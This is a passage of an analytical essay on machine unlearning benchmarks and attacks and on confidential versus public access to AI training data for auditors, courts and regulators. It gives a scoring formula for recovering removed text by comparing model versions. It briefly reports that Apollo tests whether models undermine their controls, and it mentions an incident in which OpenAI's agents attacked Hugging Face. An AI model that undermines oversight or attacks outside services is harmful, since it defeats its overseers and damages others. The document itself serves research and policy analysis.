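For TOFU, GPT-4o judged whether each answer was closest to the true one, a false one or the one that a retrained model gave. These are some of the results, in percentages:

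| | TOFU: no longer gives the true answer | TOFU: answers like the retrained model | TOFU: other authors intact | MUSE: knowledge of the other 25 books | RESTOR: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19 | 14 | 94 | 62 | 38 |
| Retrained without the data | 99 | 99 | 100 | 67 | 50 |
| GradDiff | 45 | 23 | 83 | 45 | 21 |
| NPO | 71 | 30 | 76 | 62 | 35 |
| RMU | 92 | 8 | 94 | 64 | 36 |
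| MSA | 84 | 42 | 82 | 65 | 48 |

RMU hid the forgotten authors best, but the model it produced rarely answered like the retrained model because it often refused to answer. A questioner can infer from a refusal that someone asked for this author's removal. MSA came closest to the retrained model but matched it on only 42% of the questions.

On MUSE, a standard test for membership in the training data gave the books to be forgotten the maximum score of 1.00 both before unlearning and after NPO. The score was 0.45 for the retrained model and 0.37 for MSA. On a separate measure of privacy leakage, where 0 is ideal, GradDiff did slightly better than MSA (−9 against 15), but it scored a third lower than the retrained model on knowledge of the other books.

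MSA seems to work because it uses an old checkpoint. When the researchers did similar arithmetic using only the finished model, the resulting model stopped giving the true answer to 53% of the TOFU questions, compared with 84% for MSA. A checkpoint from about 300 billion tokens earlier worked nearly as well as the latest one, but with one from 3.5 trillion tokens earlier, the model kept only 64% of its answers about the other authors. Developers could therefore support MSA with fairly widely spaced checkpoints.

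But these benchmarks add the unwanted data at or near the end of training. MSA still worked when the team then trained a small model on about 20 million more tokens, but pretraining uses trillions. A popular web page may also appear so often in a corpus that no useful checkpoint predates every copy of it.

### Does the knowledge come back?

A model can appear to have forgotten a fact because it was tested with only one wording of a question. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) wrote 15 paraphrases of each question about a set of little-known facts. They also tried asking other questions first, to make the model more likely to answer. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Under this stricter test, the models' accuracy on supposedly forgotten facts rose by up to 43%.

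They also criticise ROUGE, a common score that counts the words two texts share in the same order. If the true answer is "She was born in the city of Lyon" and the model writes "She was born in the city of Lisbon", ROUGE gives a high score, which suggests that the model has retained the fact even though the only important word is wrong.

Unlearned information can also return when someone trains the model further, even on unrelated material. With several unlearning methods, storing the weights at lower precision can bring it back. Anyone can do either to an open-weight model, so if a developer makes a model unlearn someone's address and then publishes the weights, the address may not stay removed for long.

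Singh and colleagues' method, JensUn, resists this better. It trains the model to reply "No idea" to questions about the unwanted facts, while keeping its other outputs close to the original model's. The loss has an upper limit, so training can't keep improving the score by damaging the model. After 400 steps of unlearning, the model answered none of the questions about those facts correctly in the paraphrase test, and further training on other topics brought little back. An attacker given part of the forgotten data could recover little or none of the rest, and lowering the model's numerical precision also revealed little or nothing.

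These are the best results here on whether forgetting lasts. But a model retrained without the data would probably guess at an answer, so a model that consistently answers "No idea" might still reveal what the developer removed.

### What unlearning can't promise

Even perfect unlearning would not do everything policymakers hope for. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that people confuse removing data from a model with controlling what the model produces.

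Their best example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its makers used no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse, yet it can draw something that looks a lot like him, because people had shared their holiday photographs from Disney World. Disney could have all its own images removed from a model's training data, and the model could still draw the character. To prevent this, the developer might have to remove the holiday photographs, and perhaps pictures of other cartoon mice, which would also prevent many lawful drawings.

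The same problem affects privacy. If a user supplies a man's age and address, a model might infer his illness from what it learned about similar people, even if it never trained on his medical records. Removing those records therefore can't prevent the inference.

Suppression, by contrast, may leave the information in the weights. A filter that blocks a particular phone number may also need to keep a copy of it. Neither approach controls what people do with answers that look harmless.

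Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is not a general solution and that regulators should expect reasonable efforts, not perfect compliance. This conclusion is persuasive for broad aims such as removing "Spiderman" or dangerous chemistry. Unlearning's limits are less of a problem for someone who objects only to the use of her data. If her complaint is that a developer trained on her diary without permission, retraining without the diary would settle it, even if the new model could still write a similar diary.

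Finding everything a request covers can still be difficult. If a man asks a developer to remove photographs of him, the developer has to decide whether to delete family pictures or holiday photos in which he is a blur in the background.

### Old copies can reveal what was removed

Publication also makes removal less effective, because people keep old versions. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that someone with copies of a model from before and after exact unlearning can use the difference between them to recover the removed text. For each possible next token, the attacker calculates:

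score = log(P after) + w × (log(P before) − log(P after))

Here w sets how much weight to give to the difference. Suppose a patient's record begins with a name and date of birth, and the attacker wants the diagnosis. With w set at 2, the score is the logarithm of (P before)² ÷ (P after). These are invented probabilities:

| Next word | P before removal | P after removal | (P before)² ÷ (P after) |
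|---|---|---|---|
| asthma | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| diabetes | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.80 |

Both models assign a higher probability to asthma than to diabetes, so neither would reveal the true diagnosis by itself. But removing the record greatly lowered the probability of diabetes, which suggests that the record listed diabetes. The attack also ignores words to which the old model assigned an extremely low probability, since their scores can be misleading.

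Wu and colleagues gave the attacker the first half of each removed passage and counted how often the attack reproduced the rest exactly:

| Benchmark and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

Removal therefore protects people against anyone who has only the new model, but leaves them worse off against someone who kept the old one. The risk is greatest for open models, since anybody may have downloaded both versions. Customers of a closed model could compare the two versions only if the company's service showed token probabilities and they had saved those from the old model. Removing more documents at once didn't make much difference, so batching removal requests would probably not hide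 them.

These experiments used small datasets that the models trained on just before the test, and the two versions of each model differed only in the removed data. A single page in a pretraining corpus affects a model much less, and a new release usually changes many other things too. The attack is a serious concern for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patients' records, but much less so for someone whose name appears once on a web page.

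If a developer removes a document's influence from the final model but leaves online the checkpoints saved after training on that document, people can still download a version of the model that trained on it.

Datasets are no easier to recall. The GDPR requires an organisation that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps to tell others who hold it about an erasure request, according to DATUREX GmbH's *Art. 17 GDPR*. But a developer could not reach everyone who had downloaded a dataset as popular as DataComp. The developer could publish a list of deleted documents so that other people could clean their copies, but anyone with an old copy could also use the list to find those documents.

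Deletion also weakens audits. If Gensyn deleted a document from OPEN-1B's public corpus, nobody could replay the training steps that had used it. An auditor could tell from the published hash that the data had changed, but not whether the missing document was a private letter or evidence of cheating.

### Preventing the problem before training

Keeping data out of a model is much easier than removing it afterwards. The EDPB suggests that developers leave a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people have time to exercise their rights. A developer could open a search tool to the public during that time. Someone who found her résumé could then have it removed before training, which would only require deleting a file. This seems the best way to combine openness with privacy, although companies racing to release new models won't like waiting.

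The developer can also reduce how much the model memorizes by removing duplicates from the training data, which leaves fewer copies to find when someone asks for data to be removed. Removing duplicates helps less if the developer then repeats its best pages, as the Olmo team did.

Goldfish loss, which the Apertus team uses, goes further. A fixed rule decides which tokens to leave out of the calculation:

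loss = −(sum of log P(token, given the tokens before it), over the kept tokens) ÷ (number of kept tokens)

The model still uses the skipped tokens as context for later ones. If the rule skips one token in four, a 60-token paragraph has 15 gaps. If the model predicted each missing token correctly 70% of the time, it would reproduce the whole paragraph only about 0.5% of the time (0.7¹⁵).

The rule skips tokens based on a hash of the few tokens before each one, so exact copies of a passage have the same gaps. If the gaps differed, the model could learn from one copy what it had missed in another. But if a phone number appears in different sentences on two pages, the gaps may differ, and the model could still learn the whole number.

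Goldfish loss and deduplication make a model less likely to copy its training text, but neither satisfies a request for erasure, because the model still trains on the text. Differential privacy doesn't either. It limits each record's influence on the model, but Bourtoule and colleagues point out that this influence can't be zero if the model is to learn anything.

### Matching the remedy to the request

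| What the person wants | What could satisfy it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't use my work in your next model" | Deleting it before training | Copies that the developer failed to find |
| "Take my résumé out of your dataset" | Deleting it and telling other holders | Old downloads and existing models |
| "Stop giving out my phone number" | An output filter, or unlearning that survives paraphrased questions | Possibly the number itself, in the weights or the filter |
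| "Don't let your model recite my book" | Goldfish loss and deduplication before training; filters or approximate unlearning afterwards | Summaries, short quotations and imitations |
| "Make a model that never learned from my diary" | Retraining, or SISA if the developer planned for it | Earlier versions that people have kept |
| "Never produce anything like my character" | Nothing reliable | Whatever the model can work out from other data |

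A developer can combine these remedies. It could filter the person's details as soon as a request arrives, delete them from the dataset within days and leave them out the next time it trains a model. The French regulator recommends something similar, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. It says developers can retrain periodically to handle many requests at once, and should use robust filters where retraining would be disproportionate. For these filters, it prefers general rules against producing personal data to a simple blacklist of names. Developers may also require users by contract to switch to the updated model. That could work for business customers, but a developer that lets anyone download its weights has no practical way to enforce the requirement.

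## When is confidential access enough?

Under confidential access, a developer shows its data, checkpoints or internal records to selected outsiders, and everyone else sees at most a report. A hospital that finds its patients' letters in a training set has good reason to prefer this to publication, because someone it trusts could examine the data and answer its questions while keeping the letters private.

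### The case against publishing everything

A developer's recipe for its data may be worth more than the data. The Olmo team trained many tiny models to choose its mix of topics, and a competitor that sees the final mix can skip those experiments. Companies that keep their recipes secret would have less reason to pay for such work if rivals could copy the result on the day of release. xAI has made this argument in constitutional terms against California's law. Copying could also be dangerous, because a rival with weaker safeguards might build a very capable model sooner. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both kinds of reason for withholding information about its safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

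Publishing personal data is also irreversible. Chatbot companies may train on users' conversations, which were never on the web, so one failure of a privacy filter could expose somebody's medical worries to anyone who downloaded the files.

Publication can also spread hazardous technical material. Suppose a developer removes papers on how to make a virus spread more easily. It could publish the cleaned corpus fairly safely, but publishing the removed documents too, as an auditor of the filter might want, would give readers a ready-made collection of the most dangerous ones. A saboteur could also use a detailed list of sources to choose which websites to plant poisoned documents on before the next crawl. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), two directors of the Asian Development Bank warn that requiring full openness of training data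 and weights "may introduce risks of misuse".

These arguments are weak for ordinary web pages, which rivals and criminals can already download, and for outdated training recipes. They are much stronger for patient records, private conversations and technical answers that experts wrote for the developer. But they are arguments against publishing the material, so a developer can't easily use them to refuse an examiner who has agreed to keep it secret.

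### What the public has to take on trust

With voluntary confidential access, the developer chooses the examiner, decides what the examiner may see and can remove parts of the report. If the examiner reports no problem, a reader can't tell whether there was none or whether it was in something the examiner never saw. Other experts can't repeat the work. By contrast, Spiesberger and colleagues reached a different result from the Olmo team on how much leaked test questions inflate scores, and anyone with enough computing power can rerun both teams' experiments.

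Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, harshly criticizes the structure of these arrangements. METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Anthropic has compared embedding METR's staff to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. Gyges replies that bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't remove them. METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands and no legal authority over the company, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from these companies but accepts free use of their models for research.

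Gyges also accuses both organisations of bad faith, which the evidence in the essay doesn't establish. The structural points don't depend on that accusation, because even an honest assessor has a reason to avoid disputes if it can lose access at any time, and readers can't see which disputes it avoided.

Assessors can at least tell readers how much they have to take on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public material METR saw: five passages Anthropic had redacted from one of its risk reports, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark every conclusion that relied on private evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the report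 notes otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment about the redactions.

### Who sees, who publishes, who can compel

Confidential access takes several forms, and they differ most in what happens when the developer says no.

| Form | Who sees what | Who may publish | Who can compel access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court inspection | The opposing side's lawyers and experts see evidence relevant to the case | The parties, within the court's confidentiality orders | A judge |
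| European Commission | Officials and experts they appoint see documents and can test the model | The Commission, if it protects trade secrets | The Commission, with fines |
| Assessors at Anthropic | METR's team sees roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | METR, after redactions in set categories | Nobody |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Each organisation sees material chosen for its assessment | The assessors, after redactions | Nobody |
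| Gated research | Approved researchers see or query selected material | The researchers, under the programme's rules | Nobody, unless a law requires it |

### Courts and the Commission

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant evidence, and a judge can order a developer to let the other side's experts search its training data. The experts usually work on machines that the developer controls, so their work can be lost. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times told a court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results the newspaper's experts had saved on such a machine. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspaper had requested.

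Judges can also challenge a list that looks too short. At a hearing in September 2026, copyright plaintiffs pointed out that Meta had named only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". His remark doesn't prove the list was incomplete, but he could order Meta to search again, and judges can penalise a company that hides evidence. Anyone who suspects that a filing under California's training data law is incomplete has no comparable way to test it.

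Court inspection, though, is available only when somebody already has enough evidence to bring a case, and it covers only what matters for that case. The experts can't freely tell the public what else they noticed, and a settlement can end the inspection before they have finished.

The AI Act lets the European Commission request information from the developer of a general-purpose model without a lawsuit. The Commission can ask for the model's technical documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The documentation must explain where the training data came from and how the developer obtained it, selected it, and checked it for unsuitable sources and biases. A developer that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts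 to do so, and can ask for access to source code.

The Act gives national authorities full access to the training datasets of high-risk systems, which include some medical devices. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models don't explicitly cover datasets, so it would have to show that it needed one to judge compliance. It must also protect trade secrets, so the public might learn its decision without seeing most of the evidence.

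### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may criticise a redaction publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

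OpenAI's terms, announced a month later, are tighter. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of these agreements. Over six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will review some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each person, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says that its access is not "employee-like". But Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

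Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months. They want to know whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether training encourages this. The team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

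NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports two more limits. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but less so for a finding about where data came from, because publishing that finding before a fix is no more dangerous than publishing it afterwards.

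### Can the assessors see training data?

OpenAI promised its embedded evaluators checkpoints and some training data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's first stage was to include selected checkpoints, "relevant training data" and records of how OpenAI had intervened in training. METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and read the model's outputs from that run. Transluce gets transcripts from earlier training and testing. The terms don't mention the pretraining corpus, and most of them concern post-training.

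Even the promised access is now in dispute. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access and said talks were continuing. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If Apollo is, it has no judge to ask for the rest, and its main remedy is to complain publicly, as it has done.

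Evaluators' access at Anthropic is less clear. The company says it gives evaluators deep access instead of publishing sensitive material, such as training information. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that embedded evaluators can "watch models take shape in training". METR can therefore probably see checkpoints and learn about the training process, but this doesn't establish that it can search the corpus. Anthropic also concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see, so another company could offer much less access and still call it embedded evaluation.

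### Gated access for researchers

Under gated access, researchers apply to use material that the developer won't publish. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that an independent intermediary run such a programme, so that a company can't turn away its critics. The EU already has a similar system for the largest online platforms, in which researchers apply to a national regulator that can require a platform to share data with them.

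Researchers may not even need to read the data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a demonstration in which an outside evaluator checked private training data for knowledge about particular biological agents without being able to read it directly. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets a researcher send a program to the data's owner, who inspects it, runs it on the real data and returns only the result. This answers the hazardous-data objection well, because the evaluator can learn that dangerous papers are present without getting copies. But the owner could refuse a program that might reveal something embarrassing, or run it on the wrong files.

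Stinckwich and colleagues examined how AI systems might qualify as digital public goods, a certification for open technology that serves development goals. No AI system has yet qualified. Their recommendations include creating a "public-interest data stewardship pathway" and making someone responsible for redress at each stage. A steward, perhaps a public body, could hold data that is unsuitable for release and decide who may study it. This would be much more realistic than full publication for a health ministry that wants an open model but can't publish its patients' records.

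### What private examiners have found

The best evidence for confidential access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also found that Anthropic's own August risk report understated the acceleration. Publishing the training data and checkpoints would not have revealed how much of the work AI was doing. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. NPR reports that the findings still led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

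Private review can also improve what a company publishes. METR (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version in line with METR's updated review.

Some problems never appear in a published model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Publishing every checkpoint afterwards would help people reconstruct such an incident, but too late to prevent it. Copyright suits also involve problems of this kind, as when Anthropic had to reveal how many pirated books it had downloaded.

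Publication has also let people find problems that nobody hired them to look for. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of test questions in Olmo 3's data that the developer's team had missed, and the audit of LAION-5B began because a researcher happened to notice suspicious keywords. An embedded team with six weeks and an agreed list of questions would probably have missed both. These cases suggest that publication and confidential access lead to different discoveries, but they can't show which leads to more, since nobody has tried both on the same model.

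### One medical archive

Suppose a heart clinic suspects that a developer trained a chatbot on 50,000 of its patients' letters. The chatbot tells 30% of women with chest pain to wait before seeking help, but only 18% of men with the same symptoms. The clinic wants to know whether the letters were in the training data and whether they caused this gap.

An archive this big is easier to detect than a single document. A random sample of 0.01% of the training data would contain about five of the letters and would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. But someone other than the developer would have to draw the sample, and it would have to cover every stage of training.

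The cause is harder to establish. Researchers would run a branch experiment from a checkpoint saved before the model reached the letters, training several copies on the original data and several more with other clinics' letters replacing this clinic's. If the gap averaged 12 points in the first group and 5 in the second, and varied by only a point within each, the clinic's letters accounted for about 7 points. If the gap averaged 12 in both groups, the developer used the letters but they didn't cause the bias. Deleting the letters without replacing them would be a worse test, because the model might then give poorer answers about hearts in general.

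**Full publication** would let anyone search for the letters, and anyone with enough computing power could use the checkpoints to run the experiment. It would also expose 50,000 patients, which is worse than the problem the clinic is trying to solve.

A court could settle the first question if the clinic or its patients had grounds to sue. Their expert could search the data without giving the developer another copy of the letters. The second question might never come up, since a claim about unauthorised use doesn't depend on whether the chatbot became biased. But the case could uncover evidence that isn't in any corpus, such as a contract with a broker who sold the letters. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a model's answers whether people consented to the use of their data.

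The Commission could ask the developer where its medical data came from and what it did to detect bias, and could have experts measure the gap between men and women. Testing the chatbot would confirm the bias but not explain it, so the Commission would need the developer's cooperation, or a broad reading of its own powers, to find the cause.

Embedded assessors would be well placed to run the experiment because they work near the checkpoints and the computing. But the assessments at OpenAI concern deception and control, so they would not cover a question about chest pain. If an employee told Apollo that the letters were in the data, Apollo could publish that only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found other proof. If the bias appeared only in an internal model, Transluce could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

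Gated access fits this case well. The clinic could hash long passages from its letters, and an intermediary could use software to count matching passages in the corpus. The clinic would learn the count without anyone seeing a patient's name. The same access programme could answer the second question if it included checkpoints and paid for the retraining, though no developer of a leading model is known to offer that.

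### Matching the access to the question

Confidential access can be enough when the question is specific, the examiner can see everything relevant to it, and somebody can make the developer cooperate. The clinic's first question could meet all three conditions, but a general search for problems in a corpus can't, because nobody can define its scope in advance.

| Question | Access that could answer it |
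|---|---|
| Is a particular record in the data? | Published data, a gated query, or court inspection if the owner can sue |
| Did the data cause a particular behaviour? | Published or private data and checkpoints, with enough computing to retrain |
| Did the developer pay for the data or get consent? | Contracts and emails, which a court can order a developer to produce |
| Did the developer leave something off its list? | A court or the Commission, because each can punish a false answer |
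| What is happening inside the company before release? | Embedded assessors |
| Is there a problem that nobody has thought of? | Published data |

The answers can often be published without the data. In the clinic's case, the intermediary could publish its search program, the number of matches and the retraining results while keeping the letters private. Other experts could then criticise the method, even if they couldn't repeat the search.
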